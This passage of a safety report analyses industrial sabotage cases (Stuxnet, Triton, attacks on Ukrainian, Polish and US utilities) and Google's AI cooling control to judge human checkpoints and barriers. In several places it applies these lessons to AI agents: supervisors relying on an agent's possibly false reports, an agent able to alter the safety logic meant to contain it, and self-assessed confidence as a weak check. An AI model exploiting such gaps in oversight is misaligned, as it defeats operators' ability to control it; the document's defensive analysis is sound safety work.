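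This problem is harder with AI agents, because they can face more situations than anyone could test and may respond differently to small changes in wording or data. The barrier around an agent can be much simpler than the agent itself. If an agent controls a steam valve, engineers can raise the pressure signal to its limit and check whether the valve closes regardless of the agent's command, without having to try every possible command. They can repeat the test after every change to the agent or the plant.

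Human checkpoints also need testing. Drills in which every instrument was accurate would not have prepared the operators at Three Mile Island, who needed practice with a light that indicated a closed valve while the valve was open. A similar drill for someone supervising an agent would include a confident but wrong explanation from the agent, and would record whether the supervisor caught the error and whether the controls for stopping the agent worked.

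The US Navy's submarine safety programme applies a strict version of this standard. According to Leveson, it accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or test, not estimated probabilities of future failure. Under those rules, AECL could not have offered an improvement of five orders of magnitude as evidence that the Therac-25 was safe. The Navy set up the programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. Before that it had lost a submarine every three years on average, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. Submarines changed in many other ways over that time, so the programme may not account for all of the improvement.

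## Stuxnet and Triton: false readings and an attack on a safety system

Faulty instruments misled the operators at Three Mile Island and Buncefield by accident, but an attacker can mislead operators on purpose and can also disable the safety system that should act when they are wrong. Stuxnet, malicious software that became public in 2010, interfered with uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while the control room screens showed normal operation. In 2017, intruders used software now known as Triton to take control of safety controllers at a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia which, like Natanz, had staff on duty.

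### Old readings on the screens at Natanz

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, and Natanz had thousands of them. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported from participants' accounts that the attacks were an American operation code-named Olympic Games. The Bush administration began it, President Obama accelerated it, and part of it became public because a programming error let the software escape.

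While Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges, it showed the operators sensor data recorded weeks earlier, according to Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*. Managers became convinced that human error had caused the damage. Aanonsen cautions that the sources on the operation are opaque and selective, and this part of the story rests on Sanger's reporting. If it is right, the false readings hid the fault and also turned suspicion on the staff, who were best placed to find the cause.

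An earlier version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, also took over the monitoring system to hide the attack from the operator. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it attacked only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module. That could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious. Hagerott's *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers* (2014) adds that this version attacked the system protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure. Iranian engineers had made that system digital to improve efficiency and reliability, which gave the attackers a way in.

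### How much damage Stuxnet did

The best public evidence of damage comes from centrifuge counts by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) inferred from the inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, presumably because they had broken. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak in November 2009.

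Iran's centrifuges often broke in normal operation. Officials close to the agency put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, which would be roughly 220 machines every three months across the plant. A loss of 1,000 within a few months was far above that, but the staff were used to replacing broken machines, and the plant was designed so that they could do it quickly.

Albright and colleagues also considered whether badly made parts had caused a batch of centrifuges to fail. They thought this would not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack. The plant also had a safety function that emptied the centrifuges of gas when something went wrong, and researchers at the security company Symantec found nothing in Stuxnet that would block it. The safety function may have saved some of the machines.

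Iranian officials described less damage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the country's atomic energy organisation, said that vigilant staff had stopped the software before it did any harm. Two months after their first assessment, Albright's group were more confident. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), they then believed that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges, although Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium.

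Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, rejects that confidence. She calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports her reasoning that the attack exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that the number of centrifuges grew after its discovery. A Cato Institute commentary adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not stop the programme, but we cannot tell from this growth how many machines broke, since the stock might have grown faster without the attack.

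The estimates therefore run from none to somewhat over 1,000. The usual figure of 1,000 is a reasonable inference from a count of replaced machines, but no public record from inside the plant confirms the cause. The operators' screens would not have helped them notice the damage whatever the true number was, but if it was small, they also had less to notice and deserve less blame for missing it.

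### What the operators could have heard

Hagerott, a former chief nuclear engineer in the US Navy, thinks the staff should have caught the later version of Stuxnet by ear. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, which would have caused a rising and falling whine, vibration, and at times an odd quiet. He takes the point from Langner, who blamed a "failure of the ear drums". Hagerott thinks operators should know their machines well enough to notice physical signs that do not pass through a computer.

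This standard is fair when applied to a plant's design but harsh when applied to its staff. The changes in speed were brief and weeks apart, so someone had to be near the machines at the right moment to hear them. Hagerott offers no evidence that anyone was. Operators who spend their shifts in a control room would not have heard the changes, however well they knew the machines.

Probability theory shows why the sound could have been worth more than any number of hours at the screen. An observation should change someone's belief in an attack only as far as it is more likely, or less likely, during an attack than without one:

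odds after = odds before × P(observation | attack) / P(observation | no attack)

Suppose an operator thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that an attack is under way. The attacker has made sure that the screen looks normal, so a normal screen is equally likely with an attack and without one. The ratio is 1, and the operator's estimate should stay at one in 1,000 after a minute of watching or after a year. Now suppose that people near the machines would hear a strange noise in half of all attacks, but on only one ordinary day in 200. The ratio is 100, and hearing the noise should raise the estimate to about one in 11, which is enough to justify an inspection. (These figures are illustrative.)

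A human monitor who sees only the suspect system's readings therefore cannot protect against this kind of attack, but can still help with the much more common ordinary faults that the readings reveal. The same would be true of an AI agent that replaced the operator and used the same sensors. A person who supervises an agent through the agent's own reports is in the same position as the operators at Natanz when the agent itself goes wrong, because those reports may be false.

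### Two shutdowns in Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors did not name the Saudi plant when they brought charges over the attack, but Hart Energy reported in March 2022 that others had already identified it as Petro Rabigh, a large complex on the Red Sea. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the events from public reports. The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after seven days. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

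At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers began a shutdown. The engineers on duty noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to E&E News's *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019), which draws on unpublished documents and interviews, many of them anonymous. This time the investigators searched more widely and found the malicious software. The outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000. That looks low, even if only part of the complex stopped, because the company has annual sales of more than $9 billion, or roughly $25 million a day.

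In June 2021, a US grand jury indicted a programmer at a Russian defence research institute over the attack. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the group designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure anyone nearby. The Department also alleges that in 2018 the group studied similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. It notes that an indictment is only an allegation.

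The human checkpoint that failed was the decision to restart in June. Nobody was obviously careless. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and in a laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and mechanical faults cause shutdowns much more often than sabotage does. But nobody could explain why the safety system had stopped the refinery, and the plant went back into service with the intruders still in its network. The supervisors at Buncefield did something similar each time they freed the sticking gauge.

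Idaho National Laboratory's analysts counted 41 signs that the intruders left before the August shutdown, and judged that staff had an increased chance of noticing 14 of them. They suggest that earlier attention to those signs could have let the company understand the attack in less than ten days. Analysts who know how an attack ended can see its signs more easily than staff could at the time. Even without hindsight, though, the engineers could have compared the code in every safety controller with a trusted copy before the restart.

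### Why a safety system is a different kind of target

An attack on normal control eventually becomes visible, because a machine breaks or a tank overflows. Disabling a safety system may cause no visible change, because the system acts only when something goes wrong. The harm comes later, when the pressure rises and the plant does not shut down. In *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy warn of physical consequences when an attacker can disable or modify a process's ability to fail safely.

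Listening to the machinery would not have helped at the Saudi plant, because the machinery was running properly. The useful evidence lay elsewhere:

| | Natanz | Saudi plant |
|---|---|---|
| Control room screens | Normal, from old recordings | Normal |
| The process itself | Abnormal during the attack | Normal until the shutdowns |
| Clues outside the screens | Probably sound; perhaps an unusual number of broken centrifuges | An unexplained shutdown in June; safety controllers left open to reprogramming |

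The steam-heated vessel from the earlier example of protection layers also shows how much the intruder's other powers matter. Its normal control fails about once in ten years. If an intruder secretly disables the safety system for two months, the chance that an ordinary fault will require it during that time is 0.1 × 2/12, or about 1.7%, so most likely there is no accident and nobody discovers the sabotage.

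An intruder who also controls the steam valve can raise the pressure at any time, without waiting for a fault, while the screen shows a normal reading. The operator's response then can't be counted as protection, which leaves only the relief valve. The vessel could burst in one attack out of 100, or one out of ten if staff neglect the relief valve.

The intruders in Saudi Arabia seem to have been close to this position. E&E News reports that investigators took their access to the safety system as a sign that the intruders had also breached the control system and could have seized the rest of the plant.

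Proof tests may not reveal such an attack either, because they find only faults present on the day of the test. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) concludes that Triton was designed to give the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. With that much control, they could presumably have let it work during a test and fail on another day.

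It is unclear how many people such an attack could have killed. The FBI warns of loss of life but gives no number. Julian Gutmanis, who led the first investigation according to E&E News's sources, described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions. E&E News compares this with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. That is well below this report's minimum of fifty deaths for a catastrophe, though a toxic cloud can travel further than a blast.

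### A key that someone has to turn back

A physical key switch works as an interlock on a safety controller's program: nobody can change the program until someone goes to the cabinet and turns the key. A remote intruder can't turn the key, even with every password in the company.

Only some of the plant's safety controllers needed this step, because the keys on the others were already in the "program" position. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports, citing the indictment, that the intruders installed both versions of Triton on controllers in that position. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only those controllers. The switch seems to have protected the controllers where staff had set it correctly.

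A likely reason for leaving the key in "program" is that it saves a walk to the cabinet before every change. The controller protects the plant in either position, so nothing reminds anyone to turn the key back. At Buncefield, too, the barrier depended on a small mechanical detail, a padlock, that made no difference to the day's work.

Occasionally leaving the key in the wrong position is not much better than always leaving it there if the intruder is patient. A key that is in "program" one day in 30 blocks about 97% of attempts made at random times, but an intruder with 90 days of access, like those in Saudi Arabia, can expect three days on which it blocks nothing. With several controllers on different schedules, the intruder can expect more days when at least one is not protected by its key.

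The FBI recommends formal rules for key positions, regular audits of the physical keys, locked cabinets, and an alarm on operator stations whenever a safety controller is in "program" mode. The alarm is quick, but it reaches the operator through a computer that an intruder may control. Checking the keys in person is dull and takes little expertise, and nobody can falsify the result remotely, which makes it one of the stronger human checkpoints in either case.

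### Whether a networked safety system is independent

The Saudi plant's safety controllers were separate from its normal control system, but one group of intruders reached both from the office network. The two layers were therefore not independent against an attack, though an analyst might have been right to count them as separate layers for ordinary faults.

Cutting the network connection removes the easiest route into a control system, but others remain. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. Albright and colleagues think Stuxnet probably arrived on a removable drive, perhaps carried by staff who were unaware of the malware. Hagerott concludes that separating networks cannot stop an insider or an employee who unknowingly carries the software between them.

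The advisories therefore recommend more than separation. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, using engineering computers that never connect to anything else, and scanning every drive before use. Where other software needs the safety system's readings, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets data out but blocks incoming commands. CISA also recommends one-way links and advises plants not to let vendors connect their own devices.

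Even with these protections, every programmable safety system is vulnerable while an engineer makes a legitimate change, because the key is set to "program" and a computer is connected. If that computer is infected, neither the isolated network nor the key will help. Making changes rarely and having a second person compare the new code with the approved version would reduce the risk, provided the comparison runs on a different computer.

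Checking whether a safety system is on a separate network is therefore too narrow a test of its independence. A better test is to list everything that can alter the safety logic, including laptops, drives, maintenance contractors and remote connections, and ask which of these an attacker could use. The same list shows whether an AI agent that runs the plant could change the limits meant to contain it. If the agent prepares code that engineers later load into the safety controllers, it could change those controllers without any network connection to them.

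### How far the safe shutdown was luck

The plant did reach a safe state twice, with no physical damage, partly because of good design. The safety controllers act without waiting for a person's approval, and they check themselves. In August their redundant processors compared their code, found a mismatch and shut the plant down, according to Idaho National Laboratory. A programmable system's ability to detect its own corruption is an advantage that a simpler system may lack. The political scientist Lindsay argued more broadly in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the complexity of such weapons makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. The attackers in Saudi Arabia failed despite having skill, time and software tailored to the plant's equipment.

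But the FBI explains that the mismatch came from bugs in Triton. The design turned the attackers' mistake into a shutdown, but nothing at the plant had caused the mistake. Sources told E&E News that the group apparently had not meant to cause the August shutdown and wanted to keep its access until the right moment.

Two shutdowns are also weak evidence that the self-checks are reliable. Checks that caught tampering only half the time would still have a one in four chance of catching two attempts out of two. Attempts that the checks miss are also less likely to be discovered. A version of the malware without the bugs might have left the plant running normally, with nobody aware that someone else controlled the safety system.

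The attackers were also getting better. According to Dark Reading, the first version of Triton caused a shutdown within minutes, while the later one spread to other controllers over several hours before the plant stopped. Several weeks later, the group returned to the company's network to find out how the company had responded. Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use and that attackers could design similar malware for other makes of controller.

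The June shutdown did not remove the intruders, and without the bugs in their software they might have stayed as long as they liked. A group that tested its software more thoroughly, perhaps with help from AI agents like those researchers have since tried on controllers, would probably leave fewer bugs for a safety system to catch. Setting the keys to "run" would have stopped the software with or without bugs.

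## Restoring power and water by hand: Ukraine, Poland and small utilities

The shutdowns at the Saudi plant kept people safe, but shutting down a power grid or waterworks harms people, and the harm grows with every hour that homes and hospitals go without power or water. Staff can limit it by restoring service without the failed computers. They did this after attacks on three Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015, at a Polish heating plant in 2025 and in small American towns in July 2026. In most of these cases it took only a few hours.

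### Closing the breakers in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened breakers, the switches that connect substations to the grid. About 225,000 customers lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, reports that at least 27 substations went offline. The true number must be higher, because the study also lists 30 at one company, Kyivoblenergo. Power there returned after three hours. The Washington Times (2016) reported a six-hour outage for about 80,000 customers of another company, Prykarpattyaoblenergo.

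The attackers had prepared for the operators' response. They locked the operators out of their workstations, wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so even a repaired workstation could not have closed the breakers. At least one company also lost backup power in its own buildings because the attackers had set it to fail. They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not get through to report outages.

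The companies switched to manual operation, which Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016) describes as essentially disconnecting the infected computers from the grid. With the remote link gone, someone had to close the breakers at the substations. This is feasible because a breaker is either open or closed, and a trained person can usually switch it at its local controls without a network.

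The companies restored power long before they restored their control systems. Two months later, according to E-ISAC and SANS, they were still running their networks in a constrained mode. This presumably left them less able to cope with a storm or a second attack.

E-ISAC and SANS rate the attack as minor for Ukraine's power system as a whole because it affected a very small share of consumers for a few hours. They think these companies were attractive targets because their control centres could open breakers remotely at many substations. The attackers used this remote control to cut the power, and the blackout was short because staff could work without it. The study's suggestions include requiring confirmation for breaker commands and limiting how much of the network any one workstation can control. The limit seems more reliable, because an attacker who has taken over a workstation can probably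 confirm commands on it too.

### When switching the power back on is the danger

A year later, on 17 December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, a shorter blackout than the first attack caused. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used* (2017) looked for lessons in the attackers' software.

In 2019 Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued that the blackout was meant only as a first step. He thought the attackers also tried to disable protective relays, which detect faults and open breakers before the faults can damage equipment. Crews would hurry to restore power by hand, as they had in 2015, without knowing the relays were disabled. A fault or overload could then wreck equipment that takes months to replace. This part of the plan failed because of errors in the attackers' software, and the grid suffered no lasting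 damage.

Slowik inferred the plan from software that did not work, so the plan is less certain than the blackout. But it points to a weakness of manual recovery, because crews at a substation with disabled relays might see no sign of trouble. The operators at Three Mile Island damaged the reactor by acting on a misleading light, and these crews might not have even a misleading signal. They can protect themselves by testing the relays before they close the breaker, but that takes time and expertise at every site, while customers are without power and managers press for speed.

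### Poland's unmanned substations

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck energy sites across Poland. A month later, the country's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which lists the targets as at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

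At each farm, the attackers targeted the substation that connects it to the grid. These substations usually have no staff because the grid operator monitors and controls them remotely. The attackers ruined the controllers that made this possible, so grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them. The wind turbines and solar panels kept generating. In two cases, the attackers also disabled protective relays, the type of device that Slowik believed was the real target in Kyiv.

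The farms did not need the control centre from minute to minute, so local automation kept the electricity flowing and nobody had to act quickly. Afterwards, people had to go to the farms to repair or replace the controllers that no longer started.

CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but reports that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. A senior minister had said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That figure is similar to the number of heating customers served by the large plant, where security software detected and blocked an attempt to destroy the company's data. The published evidence fits CERT Polska's assessment better than the minister's, although the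 intruders had taken a close interest in the plant's automation and the minister may have known things that the technical report leaves out.

CERT Polska found that the destruction inside the substations was at least partly automated. An attacker with such software needs little extra effort to ruin each additional site, but the utility has to send someone to every one.

### A heating plant that restarted from backups

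The attackers also reached a smaller combined heat and power plant that day, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. This intrusion became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), which attributes the short outage to the operators' prompt response.

According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the plant's steam turbine and process-water treatment system stopped at about 7:00 a.m. The attackers had locked the staff out of the controllers. From about 7:30, the staff erased the affected controllers and restored their programs from backups. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

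A steam turbine needs faster and more continuous control than a person can give it, so nobody ran this one by hand. The plant recovered because it had people on site, backups of the programs, and staff who knew how to load them. A breaker or a simple pump needs less control than a turbine. The more a process depends on its controller, the more recovering it by hand means repairing the controller.

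The staff did not know they were under attack and assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake. The plant reported the event for information only, but CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew of other attacks that day. The investigation took more than three months, partly because erasing the controllers had also erased their logs.

Like the Saudi refinery, which restarted after its first shutdown with the intruders still in its network, the Polish plant began its recovery while the attackers were still active. They stayed until about 10:10 and could presumably have stopped the turbine again. Fast recovery conflicts with careful investigation, and in freezing weather choosing speed is understandable. Copying the logs first would ease the conflict where a plant can do it in minutes. The plant also reported the unexplained stoppage to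 an outside team that could see the other attacks, which took little effort and led to the cause being found.

The Record reports that the other attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska has not attributed this one.

### What happened at Oldsmar

The best-known story of an operator protecting a town's water comes from Oldsmar, Florida. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to raise the level of sodium hydroxide, or lye, in the city's water more than a hundredfold (Pereira, 2021, *Florida city's water treatment system hacked by 'intruder,' investigators say*). An operator noticed and put the level back at once. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that alarms on the water's acidity (pH) would have alerted staff in time even if the operator had missed the change (American Society of Civil Engineers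 [ASCE], 2021).

Two years later, Braithwaite gave a very different account in Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), calling the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. He said that an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then told his superiors, and that a four-month FBI investigation had reached the same conclusion. ABC Action News reports that the FBI considers an employee the likely cause. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* says only that an outside hacker may not have been responsible.

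If Braithwaite is right, Oldsmar is not evidence about whether operators can catch an attacker. Someone still corrected a dangerous setting within minutes, and may have been correcting their own mistake. Layer of protection analysis does not count self-correction as a safeguard. People do sometimes catch their own mistakes, but we can't tell how often from one famous example.

The pH alarms were not needed that day, and they too would have depended on someone responding. A stronger barrier would be a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount of lye, which would protect the town whether the bad command came from an intruder, a tired employee or an AI agent. Manual recovery does little against poisoning because it cannot undo the harm to people who have already drunk the water.

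### The attacks on American waterworks in 2026

On a Monday morning in late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump was not working. The city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water and used water stored in a local tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026).

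Attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost automated controls or communications but kept water and wastewater services running by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night, and officials briefly advised people to boil their water.

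*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, reports incidents in at least seven states. Utilities lost the ability to monitor equipment and sometimes to control it, and some had flooding or lost water pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and operate manually for a sustained period (CISA, 2026). Officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University.

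The attacks seem to have reached well beyond the utilities that noticed physical effects. CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). But eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* notes that the count does not show that one attacker was behind every incident.

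The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, which is the most useful official finding for judging human checkpoints. They also name other factors, such as whether the affected controller ran equipment or only monitored it. They give no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In a similar attack in 2023, a small Pennsylvania town's water provider also had to switch from a remote pump to manual operation (Fortune, 2024).

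One affected organisation found unexplained changes to the control programs at several of its sites. This is more worrying than a pump failure, because an operator whose pump stops knows to take over. A controller running an altered program may show no sign of a problem, as happened with the screens at Natanz. The FBI and EPA therefore advise utilities to check a stored backup for malicious changes before loading it. They also recommend setting key switches to "run", which would have stopped Triton.

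### Whether AI took part

No public evidence shows that the July attackers used AI. The FBI and EPA describe the attacks without mentioning AI. McLaughlin reports that the attackers appear to have chosen poorly protected devices, so they may not have needed much skill or any help.

The confusion comes from a separate warning three weeks later, when NSA (2026) and other agencies announced that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in several American industries, including water and energy. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, the attackers were mainly scouting and testing, and the agencies had not confirmed any destructive attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, connects the scripts to a device that played a key role in the water attacks. That connection is doubtful because the FBI had seen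 the July attacks only on controllers from another manufacturer, Rockwell Automation.

Experts Sabin interviewed say AI reduces the time and expertise that attackers need to understand specialised equipment, without changing how they break in. If so, more groups will soon be able to carry out attacks like those in July, and at more utilities on the same day. Sabin also cites a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days around the same time, without affecting the country's wider supply. The type of plant and the cause of the long shutdown are not public.

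It is also uncertain who carried out the water attacks. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) attributes them to Iran, but by mid-August the US government had not officially said who was responsible.

### What manual recovery needs

The confirmed blackouts and water outages mostly ended within hours and caused no known deaths, so they fell far short of the fifty deaths that would make an event catastrophic. Losing heat in midwinter, or water across a large city, could kill that many people if it lasted for days or weeks. Manual recovery can determine how long the effects of such an attack last, though it cannot prevent the attack.

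Restoring service by hand depends first on people who know the equipment, and many small utilities have hardly any to spare. Chris Hughes, one of two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told McLaughlin it was scary to be "the only door" between Iranian hackers and the town's water. If a town with two operators automates and keeps one, it loses half its capacity to respond, and has none whenever the remaining operator is ill or asleep. That operator also gets less practice at running the plant by hand.

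Those people need controls that work without the network. A pump with a hand switch wired directly to its motor can run when the controller has failed. If a modernisation project replaces the switch with a touchscreen that sends its commands through the controller, the touchscreen stops working when the controller fails. An inspector who sees a panel beside each pump might still record a manual backup that does not exist.

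Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association avoids part of this problem by keeping remote technology out of his wastewater system. He told McLaughlin that keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. That is sensible for a small system whose operator is nearby, but a utility with hundreds of remote sites could not easily do the same.

The number of sites matters as much as the number of staff. Suppose *N* sites need a visit, each visit takes *h* hours including travel, and the utility has *c* crews. The time until the last site is running again is roughly:

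*T* ≈ *N* × *h* / *c*

With 30 substations, an hour for each and ten crews, recovery takes three hours. If the utility then adds remote control to 30 more substations and halves its crews, the same kind of attack takes twelve hours to undo. A water tank that holds eight hours' supply would cover the first outage completely, but in the second, some customers would run dry. (These figures are illustrative, and a real utility would restore hospitals and its largest substations first.)

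Running sites by hand for weeks takes even more people than restarting them. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time employees. Thirty posts would need at least 126. Utilities can manage with fewer people if most sites need only an occasional visit, as a closed breaker usually does, but a treatment plant that needs regular adjustment is harder to leave unattended.

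Recovery also depends on spare parts. In both Ukraine and Poland, the attackers destroyed equipment that connected the sites to their control centres, so full recovery had to wait for repairs or replacements. E-ISAC and SANS advise utilities to consider how many spares they would need and to arrange help from suppliers and other companies. A utility that uses one model of controller everywhere can get by with two or three spares if controllers fail one at a time, but those would not be enough if an attack destroyed the controllers at 30 sites.

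Help from neighbours has the same weakness. It works well after a local storm, but in July attackers targeted more than 30 Minnesota systems within two days, so nearby towns might have needed the same crews and parts at once. The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside contractors had supplied similar network setups to several victims. One contractor's mistake can therefore disable many utilities that seem independent of each other.

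There is still a good case for automation, since a dispatcher who can reconnect a line from a screen usually restores power faster than a crew that has to drive to it, and keeping staff ready for a rare attack costs money every year. But the same crews also respond to storms, broken equipment and squirrels that chew through wires, so the extra cost of keeping manual recovery possible is smaller than it first appears. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* quotes a proposal for at least $3 billion in new federal cybersecurity grants, part of which would pay for manual controls, physical safety mechanisms and response plans that staff regularly practise.

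An AI agent that replaces a utility's dispatchers cannot close a breaker at a substation it can no longer reach through the network. It could still plan the order of repairs or guide an inexperienced worker over the phone, if it runs on computers the attack has not affected. According to McLaughlin, a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is training agents to defend water systems against attackers in real time. Such an agent might spot an intrusion that a staff of two would miss, but once attackers have disconnected a controller, neither the agent nor the staff can reach it over the network.

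A utility can find out most of this before an attack by switching off remote control on a quiet day, with crews already in place, and running part of the system by hand. The exercise would show how long each site took, which hand controls did not work and who knew how to use the others. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and routinely test their backups. The best time to repeat the exercise is just before a planned staff cut, while the people who know the equipment are still there.

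## AI control of cooling and chemical plants: from advice to direct action

The crews who restored power in Ukraine and water in Minnesota still knew how to run the equipment by hand. In some data centres and chemical plants, AI now does part of the routine work that keeps operators practised in those skills. Google and the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa both started with AI that advised operators and later let it control equipment directly. Their accounts show which human checkpoints this change removed.

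### Google's cooling system

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended more efficient settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but found that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

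The system repeats the same steps every five minutes:

1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The AI discards actions that break the operators' safety limits, as well as actions in which it has low confidence. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
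4. The data centre's own control system checks the command against a separate set of limits and then carries it out.

The on-site check is probably the strongest, because it runs on a different system and its rules do not depend on the neural networks. The confidence estimate comes from the same AI whose mistakes it is supposed to catch, and it may be wrong in conditions that the training data did not cover. Even the on-site check could miss a faulty thermometer if the AI and the local system both read it. The three alarms at Buncefield failed together because they all relied on the same faulty sensor.

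Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's. The system also leaves AI control automatically if it violates a safety constraint. Either way, the site's ordinary automatic rules take over gradually, so that equipment settings don't change suddenly. An operator who suspects a fault therefore only has to switch the AI off, and does not need to know how to run the cooling by hand.

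The move from recommendations to direct control changed people's job from judging individual actions to setting limits in advance and watching for trouble. An approver might have noticed that an action within the limits was unwise on a particular day, whereas a fixed limit blocks only what someone thought to forbid. But the limits apply at all hours, and an approver with a long queue of recommendations may stop reading them.

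At launch, the AI cut the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% compared with the historical baseline. Nine months later the saving was around 30%, and the number of training examples had grown from about 12 million to more than 80 million. These are Google's own figures, and they cover only the energy used for cooling, not the data centre's much larger total.

Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. They do not report how often the local system rejected the AI's commands. Those rejections may have hidden the AI's mistakes, as the Therac-20's interlocks hid its software faults, so without that count a good record is weak evidence of how the AI would behave in a wider range.

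### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

A failure of Google's cooling would mostly damage computers and interrupt services. Yokogawa tested direct control at a more hazardous site, a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, and heating the column with waste heat instead of fresh steam saves energy.

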